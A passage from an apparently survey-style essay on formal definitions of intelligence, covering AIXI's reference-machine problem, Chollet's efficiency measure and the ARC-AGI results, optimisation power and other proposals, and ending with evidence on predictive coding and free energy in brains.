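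The change in complexity is limited, because the new machine can run the old one's programs using a translation program of fixed length. This result, called the invariance theorem, makes the choice of machine unimportant for many purposes. But the weights depend exponentially on complexity. A difference of 3 bits changes a weight by a factor of 8, which was enough to reverse the order of the two agents. A difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰.

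In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) investigated how bad the effects could be. Hutter also invented AIXI and helped define universal intelligence. Their version of the measure discounts rewards, but the central idea is the same.

### The dogmatic prior

A prior is an agent's set of beliefs before it has observed anything. AIXI's prior depends on its reference machine, and Leike and Hutter construct a machine that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose. They call the resulting prior dogmatic.

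To build one, they choose a policy that a computer could carry out, such as always doing nothing. They then describe a trap that, as long as the agent follows the policy, behaves exactly as AIXI would ordinarily expect the world to. The first time the agent does anything else, it goes to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever. They choose a reference machine on which the trap has a very short program, so AIXI considers it much more likely than the ordinary possibilities. If the odds are 100 to 1, AIXI is about 99% sure that it is in the trap.

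Obeying never changes this belief, because the trap and the ordinary possibilities give the same probabilities to everything the agent observes while it follows the policy. Bayes's rule therefore leaves the odds at 100 to 1, and the agent could discover the truth only by disobeying. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the agent expects to earn 0.3 by obeying. Disobeying has about a 1% chance of avoiding hell, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys, and continues to do so unless the reward it expects from obeying falls to about 0.01.

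The problem here is that AIXI starts with a strong belief that it never has a good enough reason to test. It still reasons correctly and does not rule out any computable environment.

Leike and Hutter use this construction to prove that some versions of AIXI score very close to the lowest possible value on an ordinary version of the measure. They choose a policy that performs terribly and give AIXI a dogmatic prior that favours it. AIXI then follows the policy for so long that later rewards, which are discounted, barely affect its score.

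Changing the measure while leaving AIXI unchanged can also give AIXI a low score. Whatever AIXI does first, there is an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and full reward forever after any other. If the reference machine gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

The same method can give any computable policy an intelligence score close to the maximum. If we measure intelligence with the dogmatic machine, the version of AIXI that uses that machine scores highest. This AIXI does almost exactly what the chosen policy does, so the policy must score almost as high. On a suitable machine, even an agent that always does nothing gets close to the highest possible score.

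Leike concludes that the measure is "entirely subjective". Once somebody has chosen a machine, the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion. But the theorems show that requiring only that the machine be universal puts almost no limit on which computable agent scores near the top.

### Why prediction is safer than action

A bad reference machine does much less damage to an agent that only predicts. Leike and Hutter contrast AIXI with Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that also gives simple hypotheses more weight. When it predicts a computable sequence of 0s and 1s, it makes a limited number of errors. The limit depends on the sequence's complexity, and switching reference machines raises it only by a constant. Each new digit tests every hypothesis, so a false belief loses credibility whatever the predictor guessed.

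An agent that acts sees only the results of what it did. Leike and Hutter describe a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted digit, and a dogmatic policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random. AIXI may be able to predict the next digit correctly, but it follows the policy and announces the wrong one because it expects that departing from the policy would lead to "hell", where it gets no more reward. If AIXI maximized only the next reward, it would predict well.

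Other agents avoid the problem by exploring more. In Thompson sampling, the agent occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, with probabilities that match its beliefs, and acts as if it were true. An agent that is 99% sure that the trap exists will therefore sometimes act as if there were no trap. Leike proves that this method eventually performs as well as possible, in a certain average sense, in every environment of the kind he considers.

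This long-run guarantee compares the agent with the best it could still do from its current position. An agent that has explored its way into a real hell meets this standard, because nothing it does there makes any difference. To prove that the agent's total losses grow slowly, Leike has to assume that it can recover from its mistakes. Thompson sampling makes an agent less dependent on its prior but does not give us a neutral way to score agents.

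### Is there a natural reference machine?

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose a machine with a special short program for hell. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but "natural" is hard to define without relying on intuition.

Markus Müller tried to determine which universal machines are the most basic from how easily each one can imitate the others. He looked for a stable distribution over all the machines, which would have given the answer, but proved that no such distribution exists.

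Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short translation program. This would exclude machines with very complicated biases, but simple dogmas are harder to exclude. Leike and Hutter calculate that a dogmatic machine with odds of 100 to 1 needs only 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the translation program has to describe the standard machine, the odds and the policy, and a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description. The proposal also requires us to choose the standard machine first, which was the original problem.

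Legg and Veness (2011) mention a different remedy in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. They expect that very powerful agents such as AIXI would then score highly on any machine. Practice would help an agent that explores, but it may not help a dogmatic one, which might spend the whole session obeying its policy.

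### A practical test

The theorems show that terrible reference machines exist, but a simple machine that nobody has rigged might still work well. Legg and Veness tested this with BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, generated programs at random, and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. They discarded programs that ran for too long. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards were reversed, so a random agent scores zero on average.

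They ran most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, an agent that only tracked the average reward for each action, three increasingly sophisticated versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and a computable approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials, every learner did worse and the approximation of AIXI no longer came first, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. This supports the suspicion that more powerful agents learn more slowly.

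Legg and Veness also varied the machine by changing the number of symbols from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapping the order of its outputs, and giving programs more time to run. The ranking stayed much the same. But these are small changes to one language, and they acknowledge that they have only one data point. They are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried.

Larger changes to the reference machine could easily matter more. Legg and Veness note that a machine similar to the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, while one similar to Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They suggest that a more complex machine could include three-dimensional space and basic physics to make the test resemble the real world. That might make the scores more useful, but it would also favour agents adapted to a world like ours.

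In a related experiment, Javier Insa-Cabrera and others put people and a simple Q-learning program into small artificial environments with 3, 6 or 9 states, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect this was because the environments had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. The environments also came from a much narrower class than the one in Legg and Hutter's definition, so the result is weak evidence about people's universal intelligence. But it shows again how much a ranking can depend on the choice of environments.

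### Do simple environments decide everything?

Alexander (2019) objects in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* that the measure is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. He says that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that don't.

Giving a figure of 100 seems overconfident. An extra bit halves the weight of an environment, but it also allows up to twice as many programs, so the combined weight of the more complex environments can fall much more slowly than the weight of any one of them. Legg and Veness found that programs of 20 symbols or more, roughly 65 bits, still had a significant share of the total weight. At 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

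The objection still holds in a more general form. The weights have a finite sum, so for any margin of error, some finite list of environments determines the score to within that margin. This is true of any weights with a finite sum, including weights that favour complex environments, so any such measure has to neglect almost all of the infinitely many environments. The question is whether it neglects the right ones. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor. That is a good reason for an agent that knows nothing about its world, but a weak one if we want to know how an agent will do in a hospital or a forest.

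Alexander proposes replacing the weights with an election in which each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. With finitely many voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow would rule out any fair way of combining their rankings, given certain conditions. But there are infinitely many environments, so fair methods exist. Each depends on a free ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters are large enough to win.

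Mathematicians have proved that nobody can write down a specific example of a free ultrafilter, so nobody can hold the election. Different ultrafilters can also produce different winners, so the method makes the arbitrary choice explicit but still depends on it. Alexander accepts this and suggests that different ultrafilters may correspond to different kinds of intelligence.

### Where the goals come from

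The sum also depends on the assumption that rewards come from the environment. Legg and Hutter realise that this is artificial, because the universe doesn't assign rewards to particular agents. When someone touches a hot stove, their own nervous system produces the pain. They say a more accurate model would have three parts: the agent, the environment, and a goal system that interprets what happens and rewards the agent accordingly.

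Legg and Hutter make the goal system part of the environment for simplicity, and because giving the agent full control over its rewards would make the measure meaningless. A perfect agent would always give itself the maximum reward. They compare this to a person taking drugs.

Using expected reward also implies that agents should be neutral about risk. A policy that always earns 0.5 has the same value as one that earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. Alexander considers environments that can also take rewards away, and compares an ambitious agent with a copy that stops playing once it has earned a total of 1. The copy misses some large rewards but avoids some large losses. He argues that which agent is more intelligent should depend on how much we dislike risk.

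An agent that does everything it can to minimise its reward gets the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter call it AIXI's twin sister and note that scoring very low is just as hard as scoring very high, because reversing all the rewards turns one task into the other. The twin has to learn about its environment as quickly as AIXI and plan just as far ahead, and it scores lower only because it has a different goal.

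A low score could therefore mean that the agent is incompetent or that it has a different goal, and we can't tell which from the score alone. To find out, we would have to infer the agent's goals from its behaviour or look for them inside it.

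## Should a definition measure efficiency or control rather than success?

AIXI gets the highest universal intelligence score by using unlimited computing power, while an equally skilled version that tries to minimise its reward gets the lowest. Some critics object that the score ignores computing power, and want a definition to count the resources an agent uses to succeed. Others object to the low score of the reward-minimising version, and would measure how much control an agent has over what happens, whatever its goal.

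### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a designer can produce a lot of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. Deep Blue was good at chess partly because its engineers had built in so much knowledge of the game. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills across some range of tasks. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent.

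His formula uses four quantities. One is skill, the level of performance that the system has to reach. He defines the other three with Kolmogorov complexity, as shares of the shortest program that solves the task:

- Priors are the part of the solution that the system already has before it starts.
- Experience is the useful new information it gets from practice. Repeating a lesson it has already learned adds nothing.
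- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that is missing from the simplest program that does perfectly in practice. If that program would also pass the test, the difficulty is 0.

For a single task, the formula is then roughly

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

The full measure averages this over different courses of practice and all tasks in the chosen range, giving more weight to tasks that matter more.

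Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. System A started with 10% of the solution and got another 30% from practice, so it scores 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. System B started with 60% and got 40% from practice, so it scores 0.5/1.0 = 0.5. On this task A is two and a half times as intelligent as B, although an examiner who saw only their final performance couldn't tell them apart.

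The main difficulty with measuring efficiency is the denominator, which consists of priors and experience. Nobody knows how to measure the priors a person has inherited from evolution, or the useful experience of a language model trained on much of the internet. Chollet proposes comparing systems that start with similar priors. He concludes that we should judge general AI against human intelligence and give it initial knowledge like ours. This makes the comparison fairer, but the measure is no longer independent of species.

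The generalisation term in Chollet's formula also has the odd consequence that an agent gets no credit for solving a puzzle when the simplest rule that fits the practice examples is the right answer. In the puzzle that begins 2, 4, 6, 8, that rule is "add two each time", so the difficulty is 0 and so is the credit. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, is built to favour agents that find simple rules like this one.

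*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, treats efficient skill acquisition as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. A scientist who learns slowly but eventually makes a great discovery is hard to call unintelligent.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a set of puzzles to go with his definition. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require very little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting. Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded ARC Prize, which runs competitions on successive versions of the ARC-AGI test.

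*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top competition score of 24% on the second version of the benchmark. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The human baseline for each game is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. The score for a level is the human's number of actions divided by the AI's, squared, with a maximum of 1. If the human takes 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%.

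An AI would therefore score 63%, not 100%, if it solved every level but always needed about 26% more actions than the human. At launch, the best AI system that ARC Prize tested scored 0.37%.

Scores have since risen quickly, but they depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

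| Model | Date of result (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably this harness) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September row comes from ARC Prize's announcement. The other Standard scores are less certain because they come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which shows the Provider Adapter score for the other two recent models.

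People disagree about whether it is fair to let a model keep its reasoning during a test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rules out any harness built for ARC-AGI-3 or given knowledge of it. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided the company reports them along with the cost. The disagreement is partly about what counts as part of the agent. A model with a good memory and the same model without one follow different policies, so on Legg and Hutter's approach they are different agents, and it isn't strange that they score differently.

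ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also saw the model turn unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and plan in its own shorthand. But ARC Prize did not conclude that the model was AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Knoop as writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games cover a small part of what people can learn, so a perfect score shows only that no gap remains on this test. ARC Prize is already working on a fourth version, which Faisal says will require new ideas.

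The test also measures only part of Chollet's ratio. It counts the actions an AI takes in the game, which are a reasonable stand-in for experience, but not what the AI learned in training. A company could train a model on thousands of similar games and raise its score without making it a more efficient learner. Knowledge that a designer builds in has the same effect. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize keeps some games private, which limits the problem but can't remove it.

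The score also leaves out computing, since an AI can reason for any length of time between actions. ARC Prize therefore publishes the cost next to the score, and its *Leaderboard* calls the relation between the two a key measure of efficiency. GPT-6 Astra's results show why the two kinds of efficiency need separate figures. With the Standard harness, the run at medium reasoning effort scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000. The run at maximum effort scored 62.7% and cost only about $26,000 because the model, though it reasoned more per move, needed fewer moves.

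### Do resource limits belong in the definition?

Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources, and he sees these limits as the whole reason intelligence exists. An intelligent system in his sense has fixed processing power. New problems can arrive at any time, with deadlines, and some will be unlike any it has met before. It has to rely on past experience, although that experience may mislead it. A program that sorts a list doesn't qualify, because it already has the knowledge and resources its one task requires.

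Legg and Hutter think that mentioning resource limits in a definition of intelligence is either superfluous or wrong. Every real agent already works under any limits that are unavoidable, so the definition needn't mention them. If the limits can be avoided, somebody might one day build a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to refuse to call the resulting machines intelligent just because they had plenty of resources. They also point out that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources used. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not count as more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

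Powerful computers are a serious problem for Wang's definition. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so it doesn't meet the definition, however well it performs. Wang can reply that a machine with enough resources to try everything doesn't need intelligence. But then we could make a system less intelligent by giving it a processor fast enough to make its resources sufficient.

Legg and Hutter's claim that limits are superfluous is weaker. In the real world, a driver who thinks for too long crashes, but in their formal framework the environment waits for the agent's next action. An agent that takes a million years over each move therefore gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second each. The score reflects real-world limits only if someone adds them, either by letting the environment change while the agent is thinking or by restricting which agents count.

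The rat doesn't refute Chollet either, since his formula doesn't include brain size. If the rat had reached human ability after a tenth of the practice, many people would probably call it more intelligent than the human. This suggests that the ordinary concept of intelligence includes learning from little experience, but not using little energy or having a small brain.

Another weakness of Wang's definition is that it doesn't provide a scale. It helps decide whether a system is the right kind of thing to be called intelligent, but not whether one such system is more intelligent than another.

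### Optimisation power

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed measuring how strongly an agent pushes the world towards outcomes it prefers. His measure uses the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent would have liked at least as much as the one that occurred. Each halving of that fraction counts as one bit of optimisation power. If only 1 outcome in 1,024 would have been at least as good, the agent gets 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

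For example, a child wants as many heads as possible from ten coins on a table. If she turns every coin to heads, she scores 10 bits, because tossing ten fair coins would give that result with a probability of 1 in 1,024. If she leaves five heads and five tails, she scores only about 0.7 bits, because 638 of the 1,024 possible arrangements are at least as good.

This solves the problem of AIXI's twin, provided that we know what the twin wants. Judged by its own preferences, it controls its rewards as well as AIXI does. The measure also requires only an ordinal utility. (This has a cost. An agent can gain many bits by moving from a very good outcome to a slightly better one, if the better one is rare enough.)

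The number of bits depends on a baseline, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes if the agent had done nothing in particular. With fair coins, ten heads are worth 10 bits. If each coin was weighted to land heads nine times in ten, all ten would land heads about 35% of the time, and the same result would be worth 1.5 bits. Agreeing on a baseline is easy for coins but much harder for a company or a government, because we would have to say what the world would have been like without that company or government.

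The result depends just as much on the preference ordering. Tossing ten fair coins always produces some exact sequence, such as HTTHTHHHTT. If we then suppose that the table preferred that sequence to all others, the table gets 10 bits for doing nothing. We therefore need evidence about an agent's preferences that doesn't come from the outcome we are scoring.

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, rather than as optimisation power alone, and suggested dividing an agent's optimisation power by the resources it used. By this measure, an agent that gets 10 bits from one attempt is more intelligent than one that tosses coins thousands of times and stops at the first run of ten heads. The dispute about resources remains if a definition measures control instead.

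### Goals that are useful for almost anything

In 2025 Jessica Taylor proposed a way to compare agents without knowing what they ultimately want. She observed that a paperclip maker is not stupid just because it makes no staples. But very capable makers of paperclips and staples would both need energy, for instance, and would both get better at harnessing it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had already argued that agents with very different aims would share many intermediate goals. Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve such goals.

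The word "tends" allows for bad luck, as Legg and Hutter's averages do. The proposal also sensibly treats pointless habits as lowering an agent's intelligence. If we changed an agent so that it regularly dug a ditch and filled it in again, it would have less time and energy for anything else.

The definition treats making paperclips and making staples equally, but it isn't neutral between all goals. Taylor notes that a very impatient agent would score low because it wouldn't build up energy supplies, and that an agent that aimed to die as fast as possible would score even lower. A hermit who wants only to understand prime numbers might also score below a moderately clever property developer. The definition also has trouble with single-step tasks. If a system deliberately answers every question wrongly, it has no intermediate goal to pursue, so the definition can't distinguish it from a system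 that knows nothing.

One repair could be to measure what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. This would work for an agent that stores its goal in a separate component, because we could replace "make paperclips" with "make staples" and change nothing else. The hermit would then get credit for what she could do with a property developer's ambitions. But the repair assumes that agents have such a component, and nobody has shown that a mouse brain does. Taylor's proposal also does not specify which intermediate goals to count or how to weigh energy against, say, knowledge.

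### Two definitions without a single goal

Another approach is to list abilities rather than look for one goal. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. The list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores correlate in people. The list has ten parts, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, visual processing and the storage of long-term memories, and each contributes up to 10% of the total score.

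On this scale, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The scores for each ability are more informative than the total. GPT-5 did well in mathematics but scored zero for storing long-term memories, so it started each conversation afresh. An AI with full marks in everything except memory would score 90% but couldn't learn a job over several months.

The definition is easy to understand and test, but it describes what it takes to resemble a capable human being rather than what intelligence is. A crow would get almost nothing for reading and writing. A machine that could prove any theorem would get the same 10% for mathematics as one that matched an educated adult. The equal weights are also a convention, and different weights could change which of two AI systems scored higher.

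Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure of intelligence for any physical system, from a logic gate to a brain. Choi counts how many independent outputs a system can produce, where two outputs are independent if knowing one is no real help in predicting the other. The system's intelligence density is the logarithm of that count, divided by the length of the system's complete description, both in bits.

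Choi illustrates this with multiplication. A 100-by-100 multiplication table has 10,000 entries of about 7 bits each. The logarithm of 10,000 is 13.3 bits, so the density is 13.3/70,000, or about 0.0002. The school method needs only a small table and rules for carrying, about 800 bits in total. Its density is about 0.017 for two-digit numbers and about 8 for thousand-digit numbers, because the description stays the same length while the number of possible products grows.

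According to Choi, a system knows a subject if its density grows without limit as the problems get larger, and memorises if its description has to grow with the number of answers. This gives Choi a reply to Block's lookup machine. A table of replies to every possible conversation of 100 words, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would have a density of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Choi's measure takes the size of the system into account, so unlike Legg and Hutter's, it can distinguish such a table from a program that behaves identically.

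Density is a poor guide to which system is more intelligent. A single logic gate has a density of 0.25, which is higher than that of the school method for numbers of up to 30 digits. Choi puts the human brain and the method for addition in the same class of systems that know, and explains that the brain has a low density in any one subject because it covers so many. But breadth is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. A program that repeats whatever someone types would also count as knowing the subject of repeating, and its description would be shorter than the one for multiplication. The definition also doesn't require a system to learn.

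Choi accepts that the figures depend on the subject and on the level at which we describe the system. For example, storing a neural network's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles its density but doesn't affect whether the density grows without limit.

### How the proposals compare

The table compares these proposals and universal intelligence on the seven properties from Carnap's and Legg and Hutter's lists. It omits definitions based on prediction. The entries are judgements, and some are close calls. Universal intelligence gets "partly" for neutrality because an environment can reward any goal, but an agent that pursues a goal other than the rewarded one still scores badly. Wang's definition has no entry for arbitrary choices because it doesn't rank agents.

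| Proposal | Fit with ordinary use | Exactness | Independence from species and body | Range | Independence from arbitrary choices | Neutrality between goals | Testability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | – | Yes | No |
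| Optimisation power | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Achieving widely useful goals | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Human-ability profile | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Intelligence density | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

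## Are brains predictive statistical models?

Supporters of predictive processing think that perceiving, wanting and acting could all come from one activity, which is predicting what one will observe. Their case combines three claims:

- Brains contain predictive models. This is an ordinary scientific hypothesis, and recordings from brains can count for or against it.
- Prediction is all that brains do. If so, wanting and moving are forms of prediction too, and a brain needs no separate utility.
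- We can describe any system that persists as predicting its environment. This would cover bacteria as well as brains, and its supporters derive it from mathematics rather than from experiments.

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the others. A brain could use predictions to see and a quite different mechanism to want things. And we learn nothing specific about brains from a description that fits everything that lasts.

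### Predictive coding

The best-known theory of how a brain might predict is predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied to vision in 1999. They built a computer model of the visual cortex as a stack of layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below and sends that prediction down. The lower layer subtracts the prediction from its activity and sends the difference, called the prediction error, back up. The higher layer then changes its estimate to reduce the error.

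Suppose a layer estimates the brightness of a surface. The layer above it predicts 10, but the signal from the eye is 14. If the estimate starts at 10, it matches the prediction but is 4 below the signal, so it rises. At 12 it is 2 away from each, so the two errors balance and it stops. If the signal is three times as reliable as the prediction, the estimate's distance from the signal counts three times as much, and the estimate settles at 13 instead.

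Rao and Ballard trained their model on photographs of natural scenes and found that it reproduced a puzzling feature of real visual neurons, some of which respond strongly to a short bar but hardly at all to a longer one that extends beyond the small area they monitor. In photographs, a line that crosses a small area usually continues on both sides, so the model's higher layer predicts long lines with little error but predicts short bars poorly. When Rao and Ballard removed the signals from the higher layer, the model's neurons also responded to long bars.

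This result was impressive because nobody had designed the model to produce the effect. But other models produce the same effect with neurons that inhibit their neighbours, without any predictions from higher levels. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to look at what brains do when a prediction fails.

### Unexpected sounds and missing ones

In the standard experiment, a person hears the same tone repeatedly, with an occasional tone of a different pitch, while reading or watching a silent film. Electrodes on the scalp pick up an extra negative voltage roughly 100 to 250 milliseconds after the odd tone. Risto Näätänen and colleagues described this response, the mismatch negativity, in 1978.

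The brain's stronger response to a rare tone looks like a prediction error, but it could also be a kind of fatigue. Neurons that respond to the common tone become less responsive with repetition, while neurons that respond to the rare tone do not. A control experiment can separate the two explanations by playing the same tone just as rarely, but among many different tones, so that it doesn't break a pattern. If the tone still gets a smaller response than it did as the odd one out, fatigue can't fully explain the difference. Gloria Parras and colleagues used controls of this kind in rats and mice in 2017 and found that the part of the response that fatigue could not explain grew from the midbrain to the thalamus to the cortex.

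Leaving out a tone is a better test, because a missing tone can't stimulate any neurons, fresh or tired. Hirooki Yabe and colleagues found in 1997 that an omission produces a mismatch response only if the tones come faster than about six or seven a second. This doesn't necessarily show prediction, because neurons driven at a fast, steady rhythm might respond on the next beat even without a tone.

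A 2013 experiment by Iria SanMiguel and colleagues avoids this problem. People pressed a button that usually made a sound but occasionally made none. When the sound was always the same, its absence produced an early response in the brain. When the sound changed with each press, that early response was missing. People still knew just as well when to expect a sound, but not which one. A leftover rhythm would not explain this difference, which suggests that the brain had prepared for a particular sound.

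### Tests inside the cortex

Recordings from individual neurons have given more mixed results. In 2012 Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener let mice run through a virtual corridor that moved past them at the speed they ran. When the experimenters briefly froze the corridor, some neurons in the visual cortex responded strongly, apparently because running had led the mouse to expect movement. But Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem reported in 2021 that neurons also responded to such interruptions when the mouse's running did not control the scene. They suggested that these neurons might just respond best to certain visual changes. Keller's group has since argued that neither the freeze itself nor the general effect of running on vision is enough to explain its results.

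Another experiment found prediction errors that didn't fit Rao and Ballard's theory. Shohei Furutachi and colleagues (2024) showed mice an unexpected image in a familiar virtual corridor. The neurons that responded most were those that already preferred that image. If the cortex were sending higher areas the difference between the prediction and the input, the response should have depended on which image the mouse had expected. The cortex seemed to amplify its response to the surprising image rather than subtract the expected one.

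Jacob Westerberg and colleagues tested predictive coding more directly in mice and monkeys, in a preprint first posted in 2024. The animals became used to a sequence of three identical images followed by a different one. Neurons in the sensory areas responded strongly to the fourth image even though the change was fully expected. When the fourth image was unexpectedly the same as the other three, those areas responded little to the surprise, and the clearest responses came from higher areas such as the prefrontal cortex. Predictive coding in its original form implies nearly the reverse, with errors that start in the sensory areas and travel upwards.

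Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos argued in 2025 that predictive coding may be a more cognitive process than people had thought, one that depends on higher brain areas. That year, a large group working with the Allen Institute in Seattle also published a plan to use the same methods to test several kinds of surprise in mice, including odd images, missing images and frozen corridors. Different laboratories had mostly studied these kinds of surprise separately, so nobody knew whether they shared a mechanism.

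The evidence that brains anticipate is therefore much better than the evidence that the whole cortex works as Rao and Ballard described. An animal could anticipate sounds and images with some other circuit.

### Brains and next-word prediction

Language allows a different kind of test, because a language model gives a probability for every possible next word. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues used the internal activity of 43 language models to predict recorded brain activity in people who were reading or listening. Models that predicted the next word better also predicted brain activity better, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, did not show this relation.

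In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues published recordings from nine epilepsy patients, who had electrodes on their brains for medical reasons, as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers found activity related to particular words several hundred milliseconds before the speaker said them, and this effect was stronger for words that were easy to guess.

Both findings have rival explanations. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth found that the layers of a language model that best predicted future words were not the ones that best matched the brain. They think the models match brains because learning to predict words teaches a model a great deal about language in general. A brain could have learned the same things for another reason.

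The early activity in the podcast study has a simpler possible explanation, which is that neighbouring words in natural speech are related. If someone has just said "salt and", the brain's response to those words already carries information about "pepper", even if the brain isn't predicting anything. Inés Schönmann and colleagues tested this in 2025 by running the same analysis on the sound of the speech instead of on brain recordings, and found the same two signs of prediction. Because sound can't make predictions, finding these signs in brain recordings isn't enough to show that the brain is predicting.

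### Free energy

Even if the details of predictive coding are wrong, a brain might still achieve the same thing by other means. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has described that achievement as lowering free energy. (The name comes from physics, but free energy in this sense concerns probabilities and not heat.)

After an observation x, an agent has some belief q about the hidden state of the world, z. Its model also gives a probability p(x, z) to that state and that observation occurring together. The free energy of the belief is

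F(q) = Σ q(z) × ln[q(z) / p(x, z)],

where the sum runs over all the hidden states. The unit is the nat, which is like a bit but uses natural logarithms.

For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 0.2 probability that it rained overnight. The ground is wet with probability 0.9 if it rained and 0.1 if it didn't. She looks out and sees wet ground. Her model gave rain and wet ground together a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and no rain and wet ground a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If she keeps her old belief, her free energy is

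0.2 × ln(0.2/0.18) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.08) ≈ 0.02 + 1.84 = 1.86 nats.

By Bayes's rule, the new probability of rain is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. With that belief, both fractions inside the logarithms are about 3.85, so her free energy is ln 3.85, or about 1.35 nats. This is the lowest free energy any belief can give. It equals her surprise, which is −ln 0.26 because wet ground had a total probability of 0.26 in her model. Free energy is never lower than surprise, and the gap between them measures how far a belief is from the one given by Bayes's rule.

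We can also split free energy into two penalties, one for failing to explain the observation and one for departing from the earlier belief. In *The Physics of ‘As If’*, Friston calls the corresponding quantities accuracy and complexity.

| Belief that it rained | Penalty for not explaining the wet ground | Penalty for changing her mind | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.86 | 0 | 1.86 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.22 | 1.43 |
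| 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 1.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 1.34 | 1.56 |

Someone who jumps to 0.95 explains the wet ground better than she should, given how unlikely rain was to begin with.

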